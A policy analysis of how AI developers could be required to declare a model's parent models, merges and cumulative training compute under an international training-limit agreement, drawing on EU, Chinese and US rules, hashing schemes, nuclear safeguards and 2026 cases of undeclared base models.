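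Each company adds 30 per cent relative to its immediate parent model, so none becomes a provider. Relative to the seed checkpoint, the second company adds 39 per cent and the third 51 per cent, so both become providers. To apply the second reading, a company needs a record of the model's whole lineage, not just its parent.

Merges raise a similar problem. If a company averages two published models trained with equal compute, the averaging itself uses almost none. The guidelines leave open whether the second model's training counts as part of the modification, which determines whether the company becomes a provider. Businesses already find simpler cases difficult. In the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies preparing for the Act reports that it can be hard to tell when a modification brings a provider's duties.

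According to the European Commission's FAQ, a modifier that becomes a provider documents only its own changes and new training data. This saves work, but it makes the parent model's name essential, because without it an inspector has no way to find out which model the modifier changed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it still linked to the guidelines and the summary template in its July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendments it described there postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and added bans on certain sexual content, but did not concern parent models.

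The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With access to the weights, the AI Office could in principle compare a model with its declared parent.

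Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the European Union, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. An employee who knew of an undeclared merge could report it through the whistleblower channel.

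*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Questions about training could easily bring up starting weights, but there is no public sign that the Commission has checked a declared parent model.

The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when the discussions prove insufficient. A false declaration of parent models would probably come to light first in these discussions, if at all.

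### China's filing and registration lists

China has two procedures for generative AI services open to the public, and which one a company follows depends on what it has done to the underlying model. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* describes both as of August 2026. Its author, Sabio, writes for AppInChina, which sells help with the procedures, so the guide is better evidence of usual practice than of the exact legal requirements.

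Full filing generally applies to companies that develop their own model, run an open-source model independently, or change a model's weights. Fine-tuning, training an adapter, distillation and merging can all require it. Registration is a lighter procedure for applications that call a filed model without changing it. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed filing and 598 applications or functions had completed registration.

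Applicants for registration typically submit the underlying model's name, provider and filing number, proof of the filing, and their contract with the provider. Provinces set their own requirements, and the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, may test the product. The contract makes this declaration stronger than the ones on Hugging Face because the provider has also signed it, so an applicant could not easily name a model without its provider's knowledge.

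An application that calls an unchanged model does not create a new one, so under the narrow definition there is no parent to declare. The registration procedure records which model a product uses, and the models that do have parents are among the 988 filings. For these filings, provincial and then national officials examine the architecture, training data and development process. They could learn a merged model's parents from this material, although Sabio does not list parents as a separate item.

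The public lists are less informative than the applications. Sabio reproduces 11 registrations from the regulator's list for May and June 2026, giving the name of each application and the organisation that registered it, but not the underlying model. Some names are confusing because they call the application a model. The "Gree intelligent model" and the "Tencent Music singing and songwriting model" are both listed as registered applications, so each should be running on a model with its own filing. A member of the public has to find out which one from the product itself, where operators must display information about the filed or registered service, including the relevant model name and number as required.

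Applicants also have trouble with names, because a model's official name in the filing can differ from its commercial name, and a provider may have separate filings for several versions. Sabio advises companies to confirm that the exact version they are buying is on file, and that the filing is still current after updates. A hash would also help here, at least for versions whose files an inspector can examine.

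The lighter procedure also gives companies a reason to misdescribe what they have done. Sabio's list of common mistakes includes companies claiming to call a model directly when they have fine-tuned it or run it themselves. An agreement with a lower limit for modified models would similarly tempt companies to present a modified model as something else.

One advantage of China's rules is that merging can bring a model under the filing procedure however little compute it takes, even if the averaging lasts only minutes. However, the procedure applies to services for the public, so a company that used the three-branch merge only for internal research would generally not have to file. The European Union goes somewhat further, since the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

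### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer who starts from existing weights therefore has to know how much compute was used to train them. The report that developers publish with a new model covers matters such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but it does not have to name the earlier model.

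The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a distilled model if its teacher was above the compute and cost thresholds and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Coverage could thus depend on which model was the teacher, but the bill did not require developers to declare the teacher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

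### Who declares what, and who checks

Most of these declarations are due when a developer releases a model or launches a service. The exception is the European notification for models above 10^25 FLOP, which a provider may have to send before training starts.

| Declaration | Who makes it | What it contains about parents | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face `base_model` field | Anyone who uploads a model, voluntarily | Identifiers and type of relation | The public | Anyone with both sets of weights; no routine check |
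| EU documentation form | Providers that use the form | Names and versions of parents on the market | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | AI Office |
| EU training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Parents on the market; teacher models separately | The public | AI Office |
| EU notification | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Total compute, including inherited compute; no required names | AI Office | AI Office |
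| China, registration | Companies that call a filed model | Name, provider and filing number of the model in use | Local regulator; users see the model's name | Local regulator, using the provider's documents |
| China, full filing | Companies with their own, modified or independently run models | Development process; no separate entry for parents in Sabio's account | Provincial and national regulators | Provincial and national regulators |
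| California SB 53 report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Nothing required | The public | No parent declaration to check |

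## What a declaration under an AI agreement would contain

No existing declaration contains everything an inspector would need to apply a training limit to a merged model. Under an agreement, a single form would need to list the model's parents and their training compute, and identify each model by something more reliable than its name.

The form below is a construction. No state or company uses it, but most of its fields have a precedent.

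| Field | What the developer enters | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Seed checkpoint | Hash of the weights the run starts from, or "random weights" | Training process entry on the EU form |
| Parents | Hash of every model whose weights went into this one | Hugging Face `base_model` field |
| Compute added | FLOP used in this step alone | EU notification, which gives a cumulative total |
| Place and dates | Data centre, first day and last day | Register of chip use in compute accounting |
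| Merge method and proportions | Software, settings and share of each parent | mergekit recipe |
| Planned merges | Models the developer may combine with this one | None |

For an ordinary fine-tune, the seed checkpoint is also the only parent, so the first two entries match. They differ if a developer trains a language model from random weights and attaches someone else's vision encoder. A merge has parents but no seed checkpoint, so its developer would write "merge" in the first field. Every model requires an answer in that field, so a blank means the developer left something out.

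The form also has to specify how developers count operations. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement uses the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the draft agreement, which is over its limit, but as 6 × 10^23 under the Commission's method.

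An inspector can use the place and dates to roughly check the compute figure. An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for a large run, 5,000 chips need about six days to perform 10^24 operations. A developer who reports 10^24 operations but occupied the chips for six weeks has to explain how it used them for the rest of that time.

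### Identifying a model by its hash

A hash identifies a file without revealing its contents. *Verde* (2025), a scheme for settling disputes about training, suggests using a standard function such as SHA-256 for checkpoints. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same hash.

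A developer can commit to a file without showing it to anyone. The developer sends the file's 64-character hash to the registry and keeps the file. Months later, an inspector asks for the file in a facility that both sides trust and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, this is the file the developer registered. A developer who produces a different file, or none, has broken the commitment.

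*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) used hashes in a similar way for developers who did not want to disclose all their training data. The developer would commit to the data, and the other party would then choose which batches to check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) extended the idea to rules on large training runs. The developer first hands over only hashes of its training transcript, which records a run's data, settings and checkpoints. A verifier then checks the transcript on a trusted cluster without seeing the raw data.

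Computing the hashes takes negligible time compared with training, according to *Verde*. Storage is a bigger burden, because *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would have developers keep checkpoints, perhaps several terabytes each, until someone inspects them. Lineage declarations need fewer and smaller files. A 100-billion-weight model takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the five models in the three-branch example would fit in one terabyte.

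A developer can also commit to many checkpoints with one string. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying training, arranges them in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each checkpoint, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. To show that one checkpoint was among 1,024 in the tree, the developer needs only that checkpoint and ten hashes. A developer could register a whole run in a lineage registry this way. If a branch later started from the checkpoint at step 90,000, the developer could show that this checkpoint belonged to the registered run.

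Exact hashes are easy to defeat deliberately. A developer can get a new hash by slightly changing one weight of a seed checkpoint or saving the file in another format. Two branches of one model then seem to have different parents. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that preserves some of the geometry of the weights, so that verifiers can link later checkpoints to it. A registry might detect near-copies if it stored such a fingerprint beside the hash.

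Anyone can hash the weights of a published model such as Llama and recognise the resulting hash in a declaration. A developer could hide the parent model by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it, but then two developers who used the same parent would file different hashes, and the registry could not match them. It is better to use plain hashes and restrict who can read them.

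A hash also cannot show that a training run started from the registered file. To check this, inspectors have to compare weights or rerun part of the training.

### Counting each ancestor once

A model's cumulative training compute is the sum of the compute added at each distinct model in its ancestry, including the model itself. In symbols:

C(M) = Σ c(a), for every a in A(M)

Here c(a) is the compute added in making model a, and A(M) is the set containing M and all its ancestors. Each model appears in the set only once, even if M descends from it through several lines.

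Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, continues training two copies of it separately, and merges the results.

| Model | Compute added (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Branch X | 1 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Branch Y | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Merge of X and Y | almost none | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Adding the two parents' totals would count the base twice and give 7 + 7.5, or 14.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the merge is legal by the correct count but 45 per cent over the limit by this one. The inspector can tell which count applies only if both branches' declarations contain the hash of the same seed checkpoint.

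If the authority adds the parents' totals whenever it finds no common ancestor, developers have a good reason to declare one, whether or not it exists. Someone who trained two unrelated models with 7 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP could claim that they share a base and reduce the count from 14.5 × 10^24 to 8.5 × 10^24. The claim would sound plausible because *MergePrint* (2024), a study of how owners can recognise their models inside a merge, describes merging models fine-tuned from the same base as the common practice. An inspector would have to compare the models' weights to check the claim.

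A branch can start from a checkpoint saved partway through a run. Suppose branch X starts from a checkpoint saved after 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP of the base run, and branch Y starts from the finished base. The correct total is still 5.4 + 0.6 + 1 + 1.5, or 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 0.6 is the rest of the base run, and the last two figures are the compute added by the branches. A developer who registered the two checkpoints as separate root models would get 13.9 × 10^24, because that counts the first 5.4 × 10^24 twice. The form therefore asks for the compute added at each step, not a running total.

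The proportions of a merge do not affect the count. *MergePrint* writes a weighted average as

θ_merge = θ_b + Σ α_i (θ_i − θ_b), with Σ α_i = 1

where θ_b stands for the base model's weights, θ_i for those of branch i, and α_i for that branch's share. With shares of 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, one could argue for counting only 0.9 of X's added compute and 0.1 of Y's, which gives 7.05 × 10^24. But there is little reason to think that capability divides up this way. According to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), there is almost no theory of what happens when someone merges models trained on different data. It also reports that merged models still perform noticeably worse than the separate ones, especially when there are many of them. The full count therefore probably overstates what many merges can do, but regulators have no sound basis for a discount, and developers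 could exploit one by shifting the declared shares.

A total of 8.5 × 10^24 is also closer to the limit than it looks, because the true figure could be 11 × 10^24 if the agreement allowed the same 30 per cent error as the European Union. Developers would have to estimate more precisely near the limit, or the authority would have to set the limit lower.

### What to report and when

Before a training run, the developer would file the seed checkpoint's hash, the expected compute, the place and dates, and any planned merges. An inspector would look up the seed checkpoint and add the new compute to its total, and could stop the run before it starts. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires a report before large runs, so the lineage fields would add only a few lines to that report. They would also show whether the run falls under the pre-training cap or the lower post-training cap.

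Before a merge, the developer files hashes of the parent models. The inspector can then apply the counting rule to the whole ancestry and ask for sealed copies of the parents. This check is the last chance to prevent an illegal merge, because averaging the parents' weights takes minutes on ordinary hardware.

When the model is finished, the developer adds its hash, the actual compute and dates and, for a merge, the exact method and proportions. After a training run, the inspector can compare these figures with the plan and the data centre's register of chip use. After a merge, the inspector can repeat the calculation with the declared parents and check whether the result has the declared hash. The declaration has to name the software version, because another version may round differently and so produce a different hash. Inspectors can check few other claims about AI development so easily,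 but a match confirms only the merge, not how the parent models were made.

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between authorising workloads in advance and auditing declared runs afterwards to catch false declarations. The two reports filed in advance support authorisation, and the completion report supports audits. An authority with too few inspectors to audit everything could borrow a technique from *SciCheck*, which selects the parts of a run to check using random numbers generated only after the developer has committed to its records. If the registry likewise chose which declarations to audit at random after developers had filed them, developers could not predict which ones would be checked and be truthful only in those.

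### Planned merges

The field for planned merges is the hardest to design because a developer starting a branch often does not know whether the result will be worth merging. It would be absurd to require the developer to carry out every merge it had planned, but a plan with no obligations would be of little use.

A plan can reasonably limit the developer to a pool of models, with a compute ceiling for each. The developer may merge any or none of the models in the pool, but must give notice before going outside it. The ceilings are necessary because the compute used on a branch can grow after the authority has approved the plan. If branch X used 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1 × 10^24, the merge with Y would total 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the limit, even though the list of models had not changed.

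A developer needs to file a new notice before the merge for any change that can raise the total, such as adding a model, replacing one with another or raising a ceiling. Dropping a model, changing the proportions or giving up the plan cannot raise the total, so the developer can mention these changes in the completion report.

A developer that first decides to merge branches after training them has not lied in its earlier declarations, and it can file a notice at that point. Merging without notice should be a breach whatever the developer originally intended, so that inspectors do not have to prove it secretly planned the merge from the start. Proving that would usually be impossible without a whistleblower or internal messages.

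No plan can bind outsiders, however. If the developer publishes branches X and Y, anyone can download and merge them without further training. An authority worried about this could count the whole pool when the developer publishes the branches.

Requiring prior notice for every merge would greatly slow developers, who find good merges by trial and error. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* notes that the usual rules of thumb for setting proportions require repeated evaluations of the combined model. With three parents and shares in steps of 10 per cent, there are 36 mixtures that include all three. If the mixture can vary at five depths of the network, as in Spheron's recipe, there are about 60 million. If each merge needed a notice and one working day's wait, even the 36 would take about seven weeks, while the averaging itself would take a few hours.

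A notice for a whole pool avoids most of this burden. All 36 mixtures have the same ancestors and therefore the same cumulative compute, apart from any training used to find the proportions. A merge that leaves out some of the pool's models has no additional ancestors, so its total can't exceed the pool's. The developer of branches X and Y could file one notice for 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, try as many mixtures as it liked and declare only the one it kept. Some methods use extra data and training to learn the proportions, and the developer would report that training under compute added.

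Pools whose total exceeds the limit are harder to declare. In the earlier three-branch example, the whole pool comes to 14 × 10^24 FLOP, but each pair comes to exactly 10 × 10^24, which is allowed. The developer could file one notice for each pair, but would have to promise not to combine the results, since merging A-and-B with A-and-C brings in all three branches. With 40 branches that each add 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a base of 6 × 10^24, any 20 of them stay within the limit. There are about 140 billion ways to choose 20, so the notice would have to state the maximum number of branches that may be merged instead of listing every combination.

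An authority could also approve merge methods in advance. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques. With a similar list for merges, developers would not need separate approval for each new recipe.

### The case for requiring declarations

The argument for making developers file these declarations has four premises:

1. The limit depends on a model's ancestry.
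2. Developers know the ancestry of their models.
3. A false statement is easier to punish than silence.
4. Inspectors can detect some false statements.

The drafters of a limit choose whether it depends on a model's ancestry. They could cap single runs and ignore ancestors, but then branching and merging would be legal. The same question has arisen in the United States. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative if the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10^25 operations, so applying it would have required knowing the parent model.

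A more serious objection is that capability does not come only from training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute when running a model can usually reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. Even a perfect record of a model's ancestry would not close this loophole. It weakens training limits in general, which makes the declarations that support them less useful too.

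Developers nearly always know their models' immediate parents but may know little about earlier generations. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model cannot be sure what its maker merged into it, and the model card may be blank or wrong. Developers therefore list only immediate parents on the form, and the registry connects the generations. If a parent is not in the registry, the company can report that and supply the parent's file, though someone still has to estimate the missing compute.

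The claim about silence needs some qualification, because the advantage of declarations comes mostly from the duty to make them. Without that duty, the developer in the three-branch example could stay silent about the merge without breaking any reporting rule. With it, the developer has to disclose the merge, stay silent unlawfully or sign a false statement. A signed statement also gives inspectors something definite to disprove, but silence is a breach too once declarations are compulsory. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it conceals a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The duty does not help with models whose existence nobody suspects.

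Strict penalties for false statements would also punish honest mistakes, such as a hash of the wrong checkpoint. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. Most wrong hashes should lead only to a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues also suggest using reporting duties to establish who is to blame. A cloud provider or host government that could reasonably have noticed a violation but did not report it may be complicit. This is a reason to have the host government countersign declarations, which would make it harder for that government to blame a false one on the company alone.

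Detection is the least certain part of the argument. Tests of weights work well on ordinary fine-tunes but less well on models with duplicated layers, and they do not help with models trained on undeclared chips. A developer who wants to cheat will choose the lie that inspectors are least likely to discover, which is why Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. Even so, a scheme with several branches may require several false declarations. If inspectors had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering each of five lies, they would have a 67 per cent chance of discovering at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a disguise that gets past a test once will probably get past it again.

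### Who may read the registry

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring which AI data centres a company owns and declaring what it does with them. They consider declarations of use highly sensitive because these include weights and algorithms, which rivals could exploit directly. They consider declarations of ownership less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

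A lineage declaration would reveal less than a model's weights, since it contains hashes instead, but its merge proportions and plans would still show a rival how a developer builds its models. Even a lineage graph without names would show, for instance, that a company trained eight branches and kept three.

A recent dispute indicates how strongly companies may resist disclosure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and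 whether its findings depended on that material. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared a private version of a report that it had published with redactions.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, argued the same day, in a reply of the same title, that a company can withhold material from publication and still disclose it confidentially to a parliamentary committee. Byrne asked for the assessment to be shared confidentially by 11 December.

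Anthropic showed an evaluator, under agreed redaction rights, information that it would not show a legislature. Developers are therefore unlikely to voluntarily disclose enough to fill a registry that foreign inspectors can read. An agreement would have to make disclosure compulsory and specify who can see which information.

| | National registry | International registry | Public registry |
|---|---|---|---|
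| Who reads full entries | The developer's own government | Inspectors from several states | Everyone |
| Main danger | The government protects its own companies | Other states learn companies' methods | Rivals learn companies' methods |
| Matching parents across borders | Only if governments exchange hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can spot errors | National officials | Officials of rival states | Researchers and rivals as well |

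A purely national registry keeps secrets best, but each state would have to trust the other's account of its own companies. A public registry suits models whose weights are already public, and Hugging Face cards already disclose much of the same information about them. For unpublished models, it would be better to divide the fields between national authorities and an international body. National authorities could hold the merge methods, proportions and detailed plans. The international body would receive hashes, links to parents, compute figures, and places and dates, which is enough to apply the counting rule and detect when models in different countries share an ancestor. It could publish the number of entries it holds and, following METR's practice, say when a finding depends on material it has to withhold.

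Inspectors will sometimes need the files behind the hashes. Baker and colleagues describe secure clusters that take in a lot of information but release very little, perhaps only whether a model complies. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on hardware with some of the necessary security features. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions of this hardware, so states would probably have to start with a small facility that both sides guard.

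## Missing parents and missing models

Inspectors at such a facility can examine only the models that developers have registered. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to declare. If the developer in the three-branch example lists branches A and B as parents of the merge but omits branch C, the entry is correct but incomplete. The omission makes the merge look legal, and an inspector who confirms only the two declared links will find nothing wrong.

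### What nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make any. Until the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on the material that each state declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while they inspected its declared material, and they learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. An account of IAEA safeguards published by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, describes a loophole that left undeclared facilities outside verification. It also lists North Korea's hidden reprocessing plant among the reasons for reform.

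The reform began as a programme called "93 + 2". According to the IAEA, one objective was to find a technical and legal basis for checking whether declarations were complete, while continuing to check that they were correct. In May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt in addition to their existing agreements. States that adopt it report on more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places.

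The International Atomic Energy Agency limits its findings to what it could check. Its statement for 2006, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, covered 78 states that had comprehensive inspection agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. The agency had found no sign that these states had diverted declared material, and it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful use. It said the same about Iran's declared material, but had made no progress in determining whether Iran's declarations were complete. An AI authority could likewise state separately whether the registered entries are true and whether it has looked for unregistered models.

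South Africa is the third case in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations about this history from PNNL, an American national laboratory. The country built and dismantled nuclear weapons before accepting full inspections in 1991. Inspectors had to work out from old records whether its first declaration covered everything it had produced. A model registry would start in a similar position, because developers have already trained many models without having to declare them.

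The comparison with nuclear material does not hold for copying. Nuclear material is a physical quantity, so inspectors can measure how much a state has and compare it with how much it should have. A state that diverts 25 kilograms of uranium has 25 kilograms less to show them. A checkpoint would fit on a portable drive, and copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. A developer could register the seed checkpoint, show it to inspectors on request, and train any number of undeclared models from copies.

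Chip time behaves more like uranium, because an hour that a chip spends on an undeclared model is not available for a declared one.

### Five kinds of omission

The table shows each kind of omission in the three-branch example. The correct total for the merge is 14 × 10^24 FLOP, and the limit is 10 × 10^24.

| Omission | What the developer does | Highest total the registry shows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
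| Missing parent | Leaves branch C out of the merge's entry | 10 × 10^24 |
| Missing model | Never declares the merge | 6 × 10^24 |
| Descendant presented as a root model | Enters "random weights" for all three branches | 12 × 10^24 |
| Vague version | Names the seed model but not the checkpoint, when an earlier one had 10^24 FLOP | 13 or 14 × 10^24 |
| Gap further up the chain | Declares the branches properly, but the seed checkpoint has no entry | 12 × 10^24 plus an unknown amount |

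A gap further up the chain is the easiest to notice, because the registry holds a hash with no matching entry and an official can ask for the missing one. A vague version is nearly as obvious. The false root is harder to notice because the entry looks complete. If the form requires an answer in every field, a developer can often hide a parent only by stating something untrue, so completeness and correctness overlap. When a model is missing altogether, inspectors have no entry to question.

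### How much of Hugging Face's record is missing

The best evidence on coverage comes from *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025 the researchers collected the parent links recorded on Hugging Face and drew them as one large lineage graph. The site then held more than 1.5 million models and was gaining over 100,000 a month, but it recorded only about 400,000 parent links. More than half the models had no model card. The researchers estimate that over 60 per cent of the graph is unknown, mainly because people who upload models often do not name a parent.

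The 60 per cent figure is rough. It may be too low, because 400,000 links can give a parent to at most 400,000 models, about 27 per cent of the total. But some models without a declared parent are root models with nothing to declare. The figure is also ageing. Bin Adil and Aamir repeated it in July 2026, when the site had 2.9 million repositories, but they took it from the earlier study. They mention that Hugging Face had meanwhile asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

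Popular models have gaps too. MobileNet, a family of small image models, had over 70 million downloads a month and only five documented fine-tunes.

Gaps matter more for long chains, because a regulator who wants cumulative compute needs every link back to the root. If developers document 40 per cent of links and gaps occur independently, a three-link chain has a 6.4 per cent chance of being complete (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The three-branch merge has six links, three from the seed checkpoint to the branches and three from the branches to the merge, so the chance that all six are documented is 0.4 per cent.

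Chains of this length are common among language models. Horwitz and colleagues examined 314,000 models and found that over 96 per cent of image models were one step from their root, compared with 55 per cent of language models. More than 5 per cent of language models were at least five steps away. The actual chains are probably longer, since a chain with a missing link appears in the data as two shorter ones.

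The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. Merging software often fills in the parents automatically, so a merge's links tend to be all present or all absent. A company that makes several generations of a model probably documents them all the same way. In the extreme case, where 40 per cent of chains come from people who document everything and the rest from people who document nothing, 40 per cent would be complete. The true figure for three links is probably between 6.4 and 40 per cent, and nobody seems to have measured it.

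Documented chains can also break later. Of the 33,870 root models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 no longer existed on the site. One of them, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, had 3,038 links pointing to it. The researchers added it back to their graph by hand. A registry could prevent such breaks by keeping a model's entry after the developer deletes the files.

A compulsory registry should do far better than a voluntary website with many hobby projects, so these figures are not a forecast. But if gaps occur independently, developers would have to document 98.3 per cent of links for 95 per cent of three-link chains to be complete. Hugging Face's figures also exclude models that companies never upload, which matter most to an agreement on large training runs.

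### How parents came to light in 2026

Three product launches in 2026 raised questions about undeclared parent models. In two, the company named no parent and users identified it. In the third, the company disclosed the parent on launch day.

| Model and launch | What the company disclosed at launch | Who identified the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0, 17 March | Use of open-source work, no parent named | Users, from a configuration file |
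| Cursor's Composer 2, 19 March | No parent named | A user of X; Cursor then confirmed it |
| Humain's humain-m3, 3 September | MiniMax as developer, "MiniMax-M3 lineage" | Humain |

The Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest high-performance AI model, developed under a government-backed programme called GENIAC. Its model card on Hugging Face credits "the best from the open-source community" but names no parent model. The card gives 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a design called a "mixture of experts"). Users found the label "deepseek_v3" in the accompanying configuration file, as Coinlive reported, and the model's dimensions matched those of DeepSeek-V3. By 20 March, KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) was calling it a rebranded DeepSeek model.

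The label alone does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, because a configuration file describes only a model's design. The licence is better evidence. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), an essay about Chinese models in foreign products, reports that users identified the base within 12 hours and that Rakuten added DeepSeek's original licence file only after they complained. Comparing the two models' weights could settle whether Rakuten built on DeepSeek's.

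Two days after Rakuten's announcement, Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* recounts that the launch materials presented it as Cursor's own new model. An X user then claimed that it was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with extra training. The essay by 王 traces the discovery to a model identifier in the service's logs that began with "kimi-k2p5". Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, replied that the model had started "from an open-source base", according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*. Co-founder Aman Sanger called not mentioning Kimi at the start "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks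 AI.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, gives a proper account of the model's base. The team compared possible base models on their knowledge of code and their ability to predict Cursor's own code and track a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, continued pre-training it on a mix of mostly code, and then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Two months later, according to 王, Cursor named the base of Composer 2.5 in the first sentence of its announcement.

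Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute had come from the Kimi base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original model, far above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would treat a modifier as a provider. Omitting a quarter of the compute could still make a model that exceeds a training limit appear to comply. If a developer left out a parent that accounted for a quarter of a model's 12 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would appear to have used 9 × 10^24, which is below the example's limit.

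Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, by contrast disclosed its model's origin. The headline of its 3 September press release already described humain-m3 as "developed by MiniMax", a Chinese company (HUMAIN, 2026). 新智元's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that a Saudi social media user boasted that the model was "100 per cent" Saudi, then issued a correction after others noticed that its dimensions matched MiniMax's. The false claim therefore came from an enthusiast, and there is no evidence that the company concealed the parent. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presented the launch as a sign of closer ties with China.

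But Humain's declaration is vague. The announcement carried by GDN Online gives the origin as "the MiniMax-M3 lineage", followed by further pre-training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, Liu (2026) takes this to mean MiniMax-M3, which MiniMax had released openly in June. However, MiniMax itself delivered the new model and could have started from a checkpoint it never published, so an inspector would need a hash of the starting checkpoint to know which one was used.

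Whether such a run was legal could depend on whether it started from an existing model or from random weights. 新智元 reports 23 billion active weights, so training on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 2.3 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the post-training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but well below their cap for a run from random weights.

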